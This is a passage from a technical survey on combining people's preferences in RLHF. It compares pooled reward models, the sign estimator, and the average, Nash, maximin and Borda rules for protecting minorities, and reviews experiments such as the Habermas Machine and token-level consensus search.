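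Pooled training can do much worse when the policy has to stay close to its starting model. Gölz and colleagues show that distortion can then grow exponentially with $\beta$. Their example has three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and almost every comparison involves $c$. With $\beta = 10$, suppose one person in 5,000 values $b$ at 1 and both $a$ and $c$ at 0, while everyone else values $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.1 and $b$ at 0. Both $a$ and $b$ nearly always lose to $c$, but $b$ wins about 2.5 times in 10,000 and $a$ only 2.2 times, because the one person in 5,000 strongly prefers $b$. The reward model therefore scores $b$ above $a$, although $a$'s average reward is 500 times as high.

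This would be harmless if the policy could answer $c$. But if the starting model almost never gives $c$ and the limit on KL divergence keeps it rare, the policy must nearly always answer $a$ or $b$, and training favours $b$. Nash learning's distortion is still at most $\kappa$ under the same limit. The construction requires a large mismatch between the responses people compared and those the starting model gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad pooled training can be without that mismatch.

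### The sign estimator

A different way of fitting the reward model might rank responses by average reward, even if pooled training doesn't. *The Sign Estimator* proposes changing only the loss function. The logistic loss fits rewards to how often each response wins. The sign estimator instead fits rewards so that the chosen response ranks first in as many comparisons as possible, regardless of the size of the gap.

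The best choice for any pair is then the response that the majority prefers. This recovers the order of average rewards if people's reward gaps for each pair are spread symmetrically around the average gap. When the average gap is zero, each person who favors one response is matched by someone who favors the other equally strongly, so each response wins half the time. Raising the average gap above zero raises the first response's win rate above half, and lowering it below zero does the opposite. The majority therefore prefers the response with the higher average reward.

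The symmetry assumption holds in many standard economic models, including those with normally distributed preferences. But it fails in the cases that make pooled training look worst. The Pell Grant example isn't symmetric, so following the majority again leaves out the grant. The paper's own example, an option that 70% of people value at 1 and 30% at $-M$, isn't symmetric either. That option wins slightly more than half its comparisons, so the sign estimator would favour it however large $M$ was.

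The method does correct how the logistic loss weights people. When rewards are linear in features and the feature differences follow a normal distribution, the pooled fit recovers a weighted average of people's preferences, with less weight on those who choose more decisively. By the formula in *The Sign Estimator*, their weight falls only about as fast as their preferences grow, so their influence levels off. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that the most decisive people have no influence in the limit. Someone whose preferences are ten times as strong as another person's may have about twice the influence, whereas a true average would give them ten times as much.

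The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people based on survey answers from real Americans. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each person was to prefer one answer to the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted a vector of reward weights to each person, averaged the vectors, and measured the angle between this average and each method's estimate. With 200,000 comparisons, the ordinary pooled fit was off by about 63° and the sign estimator by 41°. The pooled fit ranked about 13% of pairs differently from the true average, compared with less than 8% for the sign estimator.

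The sign estimator seems to tolerate some departure from its assumption of symmetric preferences, since the simulated preferences weren't symmetric. It also did better than sorting people into two, three or five groups by expectation-maximisation, even though that approach uses a record of who made each comparison and the sign estimator doesn't. The results are weaker evidence about populations with small, intense minorities, because two randomly chosen simulated people differed by only 10 percentage points on average in their chance of preferring a given answer to a randomly chosen question.

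### Who gains and who loses from pooled training

Distortion measures the loss in average reward but doesn't show who bears it. Wojtowicz and colleagues worked out how each person fares when rewards are linear in features. They consider a model that answers the same mix of questions that people judged, choosing between two responses with the probabilities its pooled reward model predicts. Each person's average reward is then exactly what it would be if a rater drawn at random for each question chose the response.

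A group that makes up 30% of raters therefore gets the response it prefers about 30% of the time when its members all agree and choose reliably, regardless of how much they care. Training with a weak KL penalty would favour the majority's choice much more often.

Drawing raters at random does worst when a small group has a very strong preference and nearly everyone else weakly prefers the opposite. The random rater will usually come from the majority, and the average reward can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best achievable. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't find this pattern in any of their four datasets, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses.

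In the chatbot data, the researchers estimated the preferences of 2,387 annotators and calculated how each would fare if people chose almost without error. Pooled training would still leave some of them worse off than if the model had chosen at random. The policy with the highest average reward would too, so pooling isn't the only cause.

Giving some comparisons more weight can correct pooled training, but only if developers know who made each comparison. If each person can have a different weight on each pair, the fit can reproduce any weighted average of people's preferences, including the utilitarian one. If everyone has to count equally on every pair, the fit can exactly reproduce at most one set of preferences, which may not be the utilitarian one.

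### When the reward model can't represent the ranking

If everyone prefers one response to another, the first gets more Borda points from every person, so it always ranks higher. Even this guarantee may fail for a real reward model, because the theorem requires that each score can be set independently, and a real model's scores all depend on the same parameters.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that a reward model that is linear in features can reverse a unanimous preference. A version of their construction has two features and three main responses, $a$ at $(2,1)$, $b$ at $(1,1)$ and $c$ at $(0,0)$. Each response has a near-copy with 0.01 less of the first feature, and the copy of $c$ also has 0.005 more of the second. Seventy per cent of people weight the features 1 and 3, and the rest weight them −1 and 0.

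Everyone prefers the copy of $c$ to the original. For the larger group, the extra 0.005 of the second feature is worth 0.015, more than the 0.01 they lose on the first. The smaller group wants less of the first feature. But most comparisons are between responses that are far apart, and these determine the fit. The fitted weights are about 0.58 for the first feature and close to zero for the second, so the copy scores lower than the original.

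The result covers the logistic loss and a wide family of similar ones. Switching to majority labels doesn't help. Ge and colleagues also proved that any rule that produces a linear ranking from majority verdicts alone can reverse a unanimous preference. They designed a variant of Copeland's rule that avoids the problem by requiring the ranking to respect every unanimous preference. According to Halpern and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy later extended the failure result to reward models richer than linear ones.

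## Which minorities each rule protects and which it sacrifices

The ten-person example contains two minorities, a pair and a single person, who want different things. With only two responses, we can calculate exactly how large a minority has to be before each rule gives it what it wants.

### How large a minority has to be

Suppose everyone in the majority values response A at 0.6 and response B at 0.5, while everyone in the minority values A at 0.1 and B at 0.9. (These are not the A and B in the table of ten people.) Let $p$ be the minority's share of the population.

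With two candidates, Borda is a majority vote. B wins only if the share $p$ that prefers it is above 50%, so a minority that prefers B never gets it.

Under the average, B wins if

$$0.9p + 0.5(1-p) > 0.1p + 0.6(1-p),$$

which simplifies to $0.8p > 0.1(1-p)$. Each person in the minority gains 0.8 from B and each person in the majority loses 0.1, so one person balances eight. The threshold is $p = 1/9$, or 11.1%.

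The Nash rule uses ratios instead of differences. Switching from A to B multiplies each minority reward by 9 and divides each majority reward by 1.2, so B wins if

$$p\ln 9 > (1-p)\ln 1.2, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{\ln 1.2}{\ln 1.2 + \ln 9} \approx 7.7\%.$$

Under maximin, A scores 0.1 and B scores 0.5 whatever $p$ is, so a single person is enough.

A pooled reward model falls between Borda and the average, and its position depends on how sharply people choose. The minority must make up 31.6% of the population when the sharpness $\beta$ is 10, and 11.6% when $\beta$ is 1.

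Real minorities can be close to these thresholds. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) asked people which quality measures mattered to them in a job-matching system. Two clusters, containing 89% of the participants, cared only about performance. The other 11% generally cared about fairness, and averaging could marginalise them, according to the study. If their stakes were like those in the example, they would just miss the threshold for the average but pass the one for the Nash rule.

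### How the stakes move the threshold

If B gives each person in the minority a gain of $g$ and each person in the majority a loss of $\ell$, the average favors B when the minority's share exceeds $\ell/(\ell+g)$. The Nash rule uses the same formula, with $g$ and $\ell$ replaced by the logarithms of the reward ratios. The table shows how the share the minority needs changes with the rewards.

| Majority's rewards for A and B | Minority's rewards for A and B | Borda | Average | Nash | Maximin |
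|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9 | 50% | 11.1% | 7.7% | Any share |
| 0.9, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9 | 50% | 33.3% | 21.1% | Any share |
| 0.6, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.2 | 50% | 50% | 20.8% | Any share |
| 0.6, 0.5 | 0.7, 1.0 | 50% | 25% | 33.8% | Never |
| 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 60.8% | Never |

In the second row, the majority has more to lose, so the average and the Nash rule require a larger minority. The change doesn't affect maximin because the majority still isn't the worst-off group.

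The last two rows may surprise people who think of maximin as the minority's rule. In both, the minority is better off than the majority with either response. B would leave the majority at 0.5, which is lower than anyone's reward for A, so maximin chooses A, and would do so even if that group were only one person in a hundred. The Nash rule also treats this minority worse than the average does. These two rules protect people with low rewards, so a minority benefits only if its rewards are low.

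A small group with mild stakes is in the weakest position. If 5% of people value A at 0.8 and B at 0.9, all four rules choose A every time, so the group never gets the answer it prefers. This may seem right for any one prompt, since each member gains no more from B than each of the other 95% loses. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness, argues that a fair procedure respects claims in proportion to their strength. One way to do so here would be to answer B 5% of the time, which would lower the average reward by only 0.0045.

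### What other people pay

Suppose response X gives one person 0.40 and 99 others 0.90, while Y gives the one person 0.41 and the others 0.42. Maximin picks Y. The one person gains 0.01, and the others lose 0.48 each, or 47.52 in total.

The other three rules choose X by a wide margin. The average is 0.895 for X and 0.420 for Y, and the geometric means are close to these averages. Among the power means between the Nash rule and maximin, Y wins only if the exponent is below about −96, so someone who gives very strong priority to the badly off can still reject Y.

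The people maximin sacrifices may also be badly off. In the table of ten people, the pair outside the majority gets 0.50 from B, the Nash rule's choice, and 0.45 from C, maximin's choice. Both rewards are far below the majority's 0.75 for B. The pair loses because the last person is even worse off under B, at 0.30. Maximin would choose C even if the pair valued it at only 0.31, in which case each of the two would lose 0.19 so that one person could gain 0.15. Leximin would make the same choice.

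A middle group like this often does best under the Nash rule, which gives its members more weight than members of the majority and still counts them when someone else scores lower. The average would choose A and leave the pair at 0.30, and Borda would choose D and leave them at 0.10.

Maximising the average subject to a minimum reward for everyone can protect the worst-off without the loss in average reward that maximin causes. In the table of ten people, a minimum of 0.30 rules out A and D, and B has a higher average than C. For X and Y, a minimum of 0.40 selects X, but a minimum of 0.41 selects Y, so a badly placed minimum can reduce the average as much as maximin does.

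Wojtowicz and colleagues showed that, when rewards are linear in features, such limits amount to maximising a weighted average that gives extra weight only to people who would otherwise fall below their minimum. In their chatbot data, the limits removed the harm but lowered average reward, and stricter limits lowered it more. Most of the reduction came from protecting a small number of people.

### A minority that loses every time

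Some groups lose little on each prompt but lose on nearly all of them. *Developments in Multi-Agent Fair Allocation* (2019) points out that when people choose a single option and split 51% to 49%, the 49% are very hard to represent. A chatbot answers many prompts, so the 49% can win on some of them.

*Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) gives the example of Alice, who likes Italian food, and Bob, who likes Indian. One of them will be unhappy if they only have dinner together, but if they also see a film, Bob might accept Italian food in return for choosing the film.

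For a chatbot, suppose two groups disagree on every prompt, and each values its own response at 1 and the other group's at 0. The minority's share of the population is $p$, and the policy gives the minority's response a fraction $q$ of the time. The average is highest when $q = 0$. At the policy level, the Nash rule maximises

$$q^{\,p}\,(1-q)^{1-p},$$

which is highest when $q = p$. A minority of 30% therefore gets its way 30% of the time. Policy-level maximin sets $q$ to one half whatever the sizes of the groups, so one person who disagreed with 999 others would determine half of the answers. Proportional treatment seems much easier to defend than either extreme.

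This protection disappears if developers apply the rules to each response separately. Every response then gives at least one person a reward of 0, so the Nash rule and maximin both score every response 0.

Conitzer, Freeman and Shah proved a more general guarantee for the Nash rule across many decisions. In a group of $n$, a person's proportional share is one $n$th of the total value they would get if they made every decision. Under the Nash rule, each person reaches that share, or would reach it if one decision changed in their favour. Leximin is guaranteed to give each person at least half that share, with the same allowance for one changed decision. It does better on another standard, because it gives each person at least what they could be sure of if everyone took turns making decisions and they went last.

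These guarantees apply to individuals, so they weaken as the population grows, and one user among a million is guaranteed almost nothing. Each of three like-minded people in a group of ten is guaranteed a share of only a tenth, although the Nash rule gives them three tenths in the example above.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* aims for proportional treatment without knowing who belongs to which group. It points out that ordinary RLHF without a KL penalty gives everything to one side when opinion splits 50.1% to 49.9%, so a tiny shift in opinion reverses the outcome. Nash learning from human feedback does the same. The paper's method uses anonymous comparisons to work out which group sizes are possible, then gives each group's favourite response at least a certain fraction of that group's share. It can't always match the shares exactly, because different populations can produce identical comparisons.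 It also uses only people's first choices, so it may miss a compromise that everyone ranks second.

### People who share no label

Maximin applied to groups instead of individuals protects a minority only if it is concentrated in one of the groups. A minority spread evenly across the groups needs as large a share of the population as it does under averaging, which is 11.1% in the first example.

A minority that makes up 10% of every age group therefore loses if developers divide people by age. If the minority instead made up half of one group and none of the others, that group would average 0.35 for A and 0.70 for B, and B would win.

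Finer groups would identify more minorities, but developers quickly run out of data. *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups* (2026) notes that the number of group combinations grows exponentially with the number of traits. Ten yes-or-no traits give 1,024 combinations, and PRISM has only about 1,400 participants. Pooling data across combinations helps, but one group's preferences can then distort the estimates for another.

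Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe an approach that doesn't require dividing people into groups or recording who made each comparison. The system learns a collection of reward functions instead of one. For any two responses, the fraction of reward functions that score the first higher has to match the fraction of people who prefer it. If 10% of people prefer response B to response A, about 10% of the reward functions should score B higher, whatever those people's age or income. The system can then sample from the collection or show several answers.

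The approach lets developers drop extreme outliers while keeping the fractions approximately right, which could harm very small minorities. A view that 1% of people hold changes each fraction by at most one percentage point, so a system could omit that view and still match the data closely.

A rule can also guarantee a share of decisions to people who belong to no stable group. *Beyond Proportional Individual Guarantees for Binary Perpetual Voting* (2024) gives an example with three people and nine yes-or-no decisions. A guarantee based on voting blocs ensures that the third person, who belongs to none, gets their way on at least three decisions. The paper's individual guarantee raises this to four, because this person agrees with one of the others on some of the decisions. A similar guarantee could help chatbot users who are in the minority on different prompts for different reasons.

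### When predictions hide the loss

The thresholds above assume correct predictions. A reward model with little data about a rare group tends to predict that its members want what most people want, which hides the loss that maximin or the Nash rule should prevent.

With a minority of 10% in the first example, the population averages are 0.55 for A and 0.54 for B. Suppose the majority's predictions are correct, but the minority's move from their true values, 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, towards those averages. The Nash rule switches from B to A once they have moved about 14% of the way, to 0.16 and 0.85. Maximin keeps choosing B until they have moved 89% of the way, to 0.50 and 0.58. The lowest prediction for A is then 0.50, so a developer who checked it would not see that the true value for a tenth of the population was 0.1.

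It takes a large move to change maximin's result here because the minority's true reward for A is only 0.1. If that reward were 0.45, a move of 37% would be enough.

In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse predictions are for people with rare preferences. In the DSP dataset, they assigned each user one of five types of preference. Three types had 5% of the users each, and the other two had 25% and 60%. In the Personal-LLM dataset, they treated the 15% of users with the least common preferences as the minority. The table shows the percentage of choices that each reward model predicted correctly.

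| Reward model | DSP, minority | DSP, majority | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 31 | 79 | 57 | 88 |
| VPL (infers hidden user traits) | 31 | 77 | 50 | 87 |
| GPO (learns from a few examples per user) | 34 | 78 | 34 | 89 |
| P-RLHF (learns a vector for each user) | 70 | 78 | 70 | 89 |
| P-RLHF with more weight on the minority | 73 | 76 | 73 | 90 |
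| PAFO | 74 | 79 | 75 | 91 |

Two of the three standard personalised models, VPL and GPO, did no better than the pooled one for the minority on Personal-LLM, and hardly any better on DSP. An accuracy of 31% is much worse than guessing, so maximin could give all its weight to the minority and still train the policy towards responses the minority dislikes.

According to Zhao and colleagues, this happens because the Bradley–Terry loss adds up errors over the whole dataset. Common preferences contribute more comparisons, and more consistent ones, so they dominate the fit even when the model is given each user's identity. The model could still learn the rare preferences. Further training on minority data alone raised accuracy for the DSP minority from 70% to 83%, but lowered it for the majority from 78% to 49%.

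PAFO avoids most of this trade-off by training a specialised model for each group and then training a single model to reproduce their predictions. Developers need to know which group each person belongs to during training, though not afterwards, so PAFO doesn't solve the problem for minorities that nobody has identified.

The gap may be smaller with real users. *P-GenRM* (2026) tested a personalised reward model on PRISM, after sorting users into clusters by their preferences. Each cluster had between 18 and 930 test samples. Accuracy was 65.3% over all the samples and 65.2% when every cluster counted equally, so small clusters did about as well as large ones overall. Accuracy ranged from 58% in the worst cluster to 75% in the best, although some of that spread could be chance. The test also wouldn't detect poor predictions for people whose preferences are much rarer than those of their cluster's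 average member.

A lot of individual preference is left to predict. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), reward models without information about the user chose the right response 70–75% of the time at best. A model given the criteria that mattered to each user was right about 98–99% of the time.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the scores that seven open reward models gave to survey answers with the opinions of 60 groups of Americans. The models differed in how well they matched people overall, but they tended to favour the same groups, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Averaging several reward models is therefore unlikely to remove the bias. Prompting the models to take a particular group's perspective didn't correct it. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) also found significant differences between demographic groups in all eight models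 it tested, though these tended to be smaller in the most accurate models.

Speakers of a minority dialect are a particular concern because they may lose on every prompt. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) documents bias against African American Language in reward models and notes that little is known about who labels most of the data.

Some biases matter only under certain rules. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) gave a reward model identical responses to prompts that differed only in the race or gender they mentioned. Scores were about 0.24 higher, on the model's own scale, when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. This constant difference doesn't affect training methods that compare only responses to the same prompt. If an individual reward model added a similar constant to some raters' predicted rewards, averaging would still rank responses the same way,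 but maximin and the Nash rule would give those raters too little weight.

### When a minority should not get its way

The threshold calculation does not depend on why people prefer B. Suppose the prompt asks whether vaccines cause autism, A correctly says no, and B says yes. If 8% of people believed the false claim and felt strongly about it, the Nash rule would choose B. Maximin would choose B even if there were only one such person. Borda would choose A, but only because most people are right about this question, and it would repeat any error that most people share.

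The same problem arises when a minority wants something harmful, such as abuse directed at a neighbour. The neighbour's loss counts only if developers predict the neighbour's rewards too. Even then, a rule that adds up approval would allow the abuse if enough people enjoyed it.

For factual questions, developers could give more weight to people with relevant expertise. Conitzer and colleagues raise this possibility in their 2024 position paper and note that it departs from the usual democratic principle of treating voters alike. The extra weight makes sense where there is a right answer that experts are more likely to know. It is much harder to justify on moral questions, because others would object to some people having more weight.

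A more thorough solution is to limit what is aggregated. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences can be morally unacceptable or reflect adaptation to an oppressive situation. Where preferences are a poor guide, it recommends aligning AI systems with standards suited to their role. A tutor, for example, should give correct answers whether or not students like them. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) similarly argues for setting some requirements before deployment, because a system that only imitates people's stated preferences will also copy their oversights.

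Gabriel, a research scientist at DeepMind, argues that AI systems that shape a society's basic institutions must support citizens' rights, be open to public justification and pay particular attention to the worst-off. A right gives little protection if 51% of raters can vote it away, or if someone with very low predicted rewards can override it.

Developers can remove responses that break a rule on accuracy or serious harm, then combine people's rewards for the rest. Of the four aggregation rules, only Borda can rank the remaining responses differently after this removal. In the earlier example, where six people ranked X, Y, Z and four ranked Y, Z, X, Borda chose Y. If developers remove Z before counting, X wins by six points to four.

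Conitzer and colleagues also describe a design in which the "voters" are ethical principles. People justify their rankings by saying how well each response satisfies principles from a fixed list. The system learns to score responses by each principle and combine the scores. A wish to see someone humiliated would carry little weight unless a principle on the list supported it.

Someone still has to choose the limits, and a majority could use them to label a minority's wishes harmful. Halpern and colleagues point out that a written constitution for an AI system also combines people's views, and that its principles can conflict. An account presented at the University of Oxford tries to address this by aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process, so that developers can justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects. But Schuster and Kilov argue, according to the summary in MINT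 Research's *Paper in AI & Society (2025)*, that current methods (crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutions) lack enough legitimacy to settle reasonable moral disagreements.

The case for limits is therefore strongest for factual accuracy and serious harm to others, and weak for contested moral questions. Many remaining disagreements don't need one collective answer. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group that can't agree on a restaurant and splits up, so nobody has to eat somewhere they really dislike. People who want answers in their own dialect can have them without affecting anyone else. Personalisation doesn't work for a government system that has to treat all citizens alike, and it still depends on good predictions for people with rare preferences.

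The final table compares the rules for minorities whose wishes do belong in the aggregation. It assumes good predictions except in the last row.

| Kind of minority | Average | Maximin | Nash | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly off, with a lot at stake | Wins if its total gain exceeds the majority's total loss | Wins at any size | Wins at a smaller size than under the average | Loses unless a compromise is available |
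| Badly off, with little at stake | Usually loses | Wins at any size | Wins if large enough | Usually loses |
| Better off than the majority | Wins if its stakes are high enough | Loses if its choice would lower the majority's reward | Has to be larger than under the average | Usually loses |
| Middle group, below the majority but above the worst-off | Has ordinary weight | Can lose a lot for a small gain to the worst-off | Has more weight than the majority | Has ordinary weight |
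| No shared label | Has ordinary weight | Protected as individuals, but not when spread across groups | Protected as individuals, but not when spread across groups | Has ordinary weight |
| Outvoted on every prompt | Loses every time | Can get half the answers at the policy level | Can get its proportional share at the policy level | Loses every time |
| Pulled towards the average by poor predictions | Loses influence | Loses protection once it no longer looks worst off | Can lose protection after a small error | Can have its votes counted for the other side |

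## Experiments that compared aggregation rules

The thresholds for minorities come from invented rewards. Testing whether the rules differ in practice would require predicting real people's rewards, changing only the rule, and asking the same people what they think of the results. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) appears to contain the first direct test. It used the rules to choose between written statements, not to train a policy.

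### Consensus statements for small groups

The researchers wanted a language model to write statements that people with differing views could all endorse. They recruited 3,211 people in the UK and put them in groups of four or five to answer questions such as "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" Each round had five steps.

1. Every participant writes a short opinion.
2. A fine-tuned version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, reads the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements.
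3. A reward model takes one participant's opinion at a time and predicts how much that person would agree with each candidate.
4. A social welfare function combines the predictions, and the group sees the candidate with the highest score.
5. Participants rate the statement for agreement and for quality, each on a seven-point scale.

The main system used the average in the fourth step. For comparison, participants rated statements from the same fine-tuned model without selection, and from ordinary Chinchilla with and without examples in its prompt. The table covers divisive questions, where at least one person in the group took the other side on a simple position such as "We should lower the speed limit". The first column gives the share of statements that divided the group less than this position did. The second gives the share of rounds in which everyone at least mildly agreed with a statement.

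| System | Less divisive than the position | Unanimous support |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, best of 16 by average | 65.6% | 40.8% |
| Fine-tuned, no selection | 58.8% | 31.9% |
| Prompted with examples | 53.1% | 31.6% |
| Prompted without examples | 54.6% | 33.8% |

The statements also reflected the particular group's opinions. The researchers sometimes secretly left one or two people's opinions out of the model's input. Those people rated their agreement with the statements 0.47 points lower than the others did, but rated the statements' quality about the same. Pleasant, generic statements would not produce that gap.

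A further experiment kept the same model and predictor but varied the aggregation rule, selecting one statement by the average, one by the product and one by the minimum. Participants rated the statements, and the researchers calculated each group's actual average, product and minimum from the ratings. If the rule mattered, each statement should have scored highest on the measure used to select it.

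None of the three statements had the expected advantage. Only one of the nine comparisons (three pairs of rules on three measures) differed reliably from chance. In that comparison, the statement selected by the average had a higher minimum rating than the one selected by the minimum, which is the opposite of what was expected. With nine comparisons, one such result could well be a coincidence.

### Why the rule made no visible difference

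The researchers suspect that selecting by the average already helps the least satisfied person. This is plausible because the groups are small. In a group of five, four ratings of 7 and one of 1 average 5.8, the same as four ratings of 6 and one of 5. Changing one rating from 7 to 1 lowers the average by 1.2 there, but would lower it by only 0.006 among 1,000 people.

The candidates may also have been too similar. All 16 came from one model given the same opinions, so they probably differed more in how well they were written than in whose opinions they favored. Selecting by the average, rather than not selecting at all, raised the rate of unanimous support by only nine points. Two rules that both avoid the bad candidates are likely to differ by less than that.

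A rough calculation shows how these two explanations combine with noisy predictions. Suppose each person's rating of a candidate is the candidate's general quality plus a personal deviation, each with a standard deviation of one point. With five people, 16 candidates and perfect predictions, selecting by the minimum raises the lowest rating by less than 0.2 points compared with selecting by the average. If each prediction also has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point, selecting by the average does slightly better, even on the lowest rating, because errors partly cancel in an average, while the lowest prediction is often one that is too low. The odd result might therefore not be a coincidence, though a gap this small would be hard to detect.

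The reward model also learned from comparisons, which do not determine the overall level of each person's rewards. The minimum rule may therefore have favored whoever the model happened to score lowest, instead of the person who was least satisfied.

The choice of questions further diluted any difference between the rules. Everyone in the group took the same side on about half the questions about familiar topics and more than 60% of those about new topics. If the rules differ only on divisive questions, including an equal number of questions that don't divide the group halves the average difference, so detecting it takes about four times as many groups.

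The null result is good evidence that the choice between these rules matters little when a small group picks from a few drafts of similar quality. It is much weaker evidence about RLHF, because selection can only pick something the model has already written, whereas training can move a policy towards responses it would otherwise almost never give. A chatbot also serves far more than five people, so a single dissenter has almost no weight in the average.

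### The Habermas Machine

The next version of the system combined rankings instead of reward amounts. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It again drafts candidate statements, predicts how each participant would rank them, and holds a simulated election. Participants see several of the resulting statements, rank them and write critiques of the winner. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and participants vote again.

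In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain the change by questioning an assumption behind averages and minimums, that one person's strength of preference can be weighed against another's. They give the Schulze method as an example of a rule for the election.

1. For every pair of candidates, count how many people rank each one above the other.
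2. Draw an arrow from the winner of each pair to the loser, and label it with the number of people on the winning side.
3. For any two candidates X and Y, find every chain of arrows that leads from X to Y. A chain is as strong as its weakest arrow. Keep the strongest chain.
4. Rank X above Y if the strongest chain from X to Y is stronger than the strongest chain from Y to X.

Suppose four people rank three statements X, Y, Z, three rank them Y, Z, X, and three rank them Z, X, Y. X beats Y by seven votes to three, Y beats Z by seven to three, and Z beats X by six to four, which forms a Condorcet cycle. The path from X through Y to Z has a strength of 7 and the direct path from Z back to X has a strength of 6, so X ranks above Z. X also ranks above Y, because the path from X to Y has a strength of 7 and the path from Y through Z to X has a strength of 6. X therefore wins, which in effect goes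 against the narrowest majority in the cycle.

If one candidate beats every other head to head, no arrow points to it and it wins automatically. In the table of ten people and four responses, that candidate is D, the majority's favourite. D still wins under the Schulze method if developers add copies of B, whereas three copies were enough to make B win under Borda. Tessler and colleagues wanted this property, which is called independence of clones.

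The method gives a minority no special protection. If three people in a group of five share a favourite, that favourite wins, however much the other two dislike it.

### What happened to minority views

To measure how far each statement leaned towards either side, the researchers used a language model to turn every opinion and statement into a list of numbers, then placed each text on a line between "agree" and "disagree". They used these positions to estimate how much weight each statement gave to the minority's opinions.

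On average, the minority made up 29% of a group. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the statements revised after critiques. Tessler and colleagues think the first statement tended to appeal to the majority, which prompted critiques from the minority that the revision then took into account.

People's own positions, however, shifted toward the majority more often than toward the minority. The majority grew during deliberation in 29–32% of rounds, and the minority grew in 20–26%. A minority can therefore lose members even when it has more than its share of the text.

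The weight of 0.36 can't be credited to the Schulze method. The rule was the same before and after the critiques, so it can't explain the rise. The first figure could also come from the drafting model, which had read everyone's opinion. Tessler and colleagues (2026) tested the system with parts removed and found that the simulated election contributed most to participants' endorsement. But the election includes both the predictions and the rule. Separating their effects would require a version that keeps the predictions and replaces the Schulze method with Borda or the average.

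The comparison with human mediators also tested the whole system, so it does not isolate the effect of the aggregation rule. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time, and outside raters saw no clear difference in whether the two statements included the minority's view.

The 2026 paper also proposes a method for larger groups, where the choice of aggregation rule could matter more. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, each table would agree on a statement, and the system would then look for agreement between tables. If a tenth of the residents share an unpopular view and sit one to a table, they could lose at all 100 tables. No statement expressing their view would then reach the later stages, whatever rule those stages used.

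### Training a model on the same predictions

The published test closest to RLHF is the survey experiment by Srewa and colleagues. Each country had its own predictor, which estimated how its people would divide between the answers. The researchers kept the predictors the same and changed only the rule for combining the rewards, using the minimum, the average, the maximum or their adaptive weights.

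In one task, the model had to estimate what share of people would choose each answer. When the researchers rewarded it for how closely its estimates matched each country's shares, the choice of aggregation rule made almost no difference. The worst-served country had an error of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 under all four rules.

In the other task, the model had to rank the answers. The researchers tried three ways of calculating each country's reward. The first measured how well the model's ranking correlated with the country's own, the second gave credit for each answer in the right position, with more for the top positions, and the third gave credit only for an exact match. The table shows the worst-served country's score on the second measure.

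| Reward for each country | Minimum | Average | Maximum | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between rankings | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Answers in the right position | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Exact match | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

The minimum rule never produced the best score for the worst-served country. Training on the reward of the best-served country did at least as well as the minimum in every row of the table. The paper's text gives 0.61 as the worst-served country's score under adaptive weights, but in the table 0.61 is the average over countries, and the worst-served country scored 0.45.

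These gaps are small and the table gives no margins of error, so they don't establish that the maximum protects anyone. More likely, the countries' answers were similar enough that improving the model for one improved it for the rest. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the survey data may make agreement between groups relatively easy.

The researchers standardised the combined rewards before each training step, so a rule could not push the model further from its starting point merely by producing larger gaps between scores. This makes the comparison fairer than most. However, they measured success with the same predictors that supplied the rewards, so if a predictor was wrong about a country, the model could score well while serving that country badly. The study also left out the product and the Borda rule.

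Other training experiments, such as the one behind MaxMin-RLHF's win rates, changed the reward models as well as the rule.

### Searching for a statement word by word

If the drafts were too similar to show a difference between the rules, a better search for candidates might reveal one. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) builds a statement one token (a word or part of one) at a time. It represents each participant by a copy of Llama 3.1 8B given that person's opinion, and treats the probability the model assigns to a piece of text as a sign of how well the text fits that opinion. At each step, its best method keeps the four partial statements that best fit the least satisfied participant.

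They tested it on three questions from the Habermas Machine's data. Each statement's score was its highest perplexity for any participant, so lower scores were better. Perplexity measures how unexpected the statement is to the model that represents that participant.

| Method | Worst participant's perplexity |
|---|---|
| Four partial statements kept at each step | 2.87 |
| Looking four tokens ahead | 4.18 |
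| Best of four complete drafts | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine's procedure, with Llama | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine statement | 15.69 |

The first three methods all apply maximin to the same predictions and differ only in how they search. The large gap between the first and the third suggests that picking from a handful of drafts falls well short of the best result possible under a rule. This supports the idea that a lack of variety contributed to the 2022 null result.

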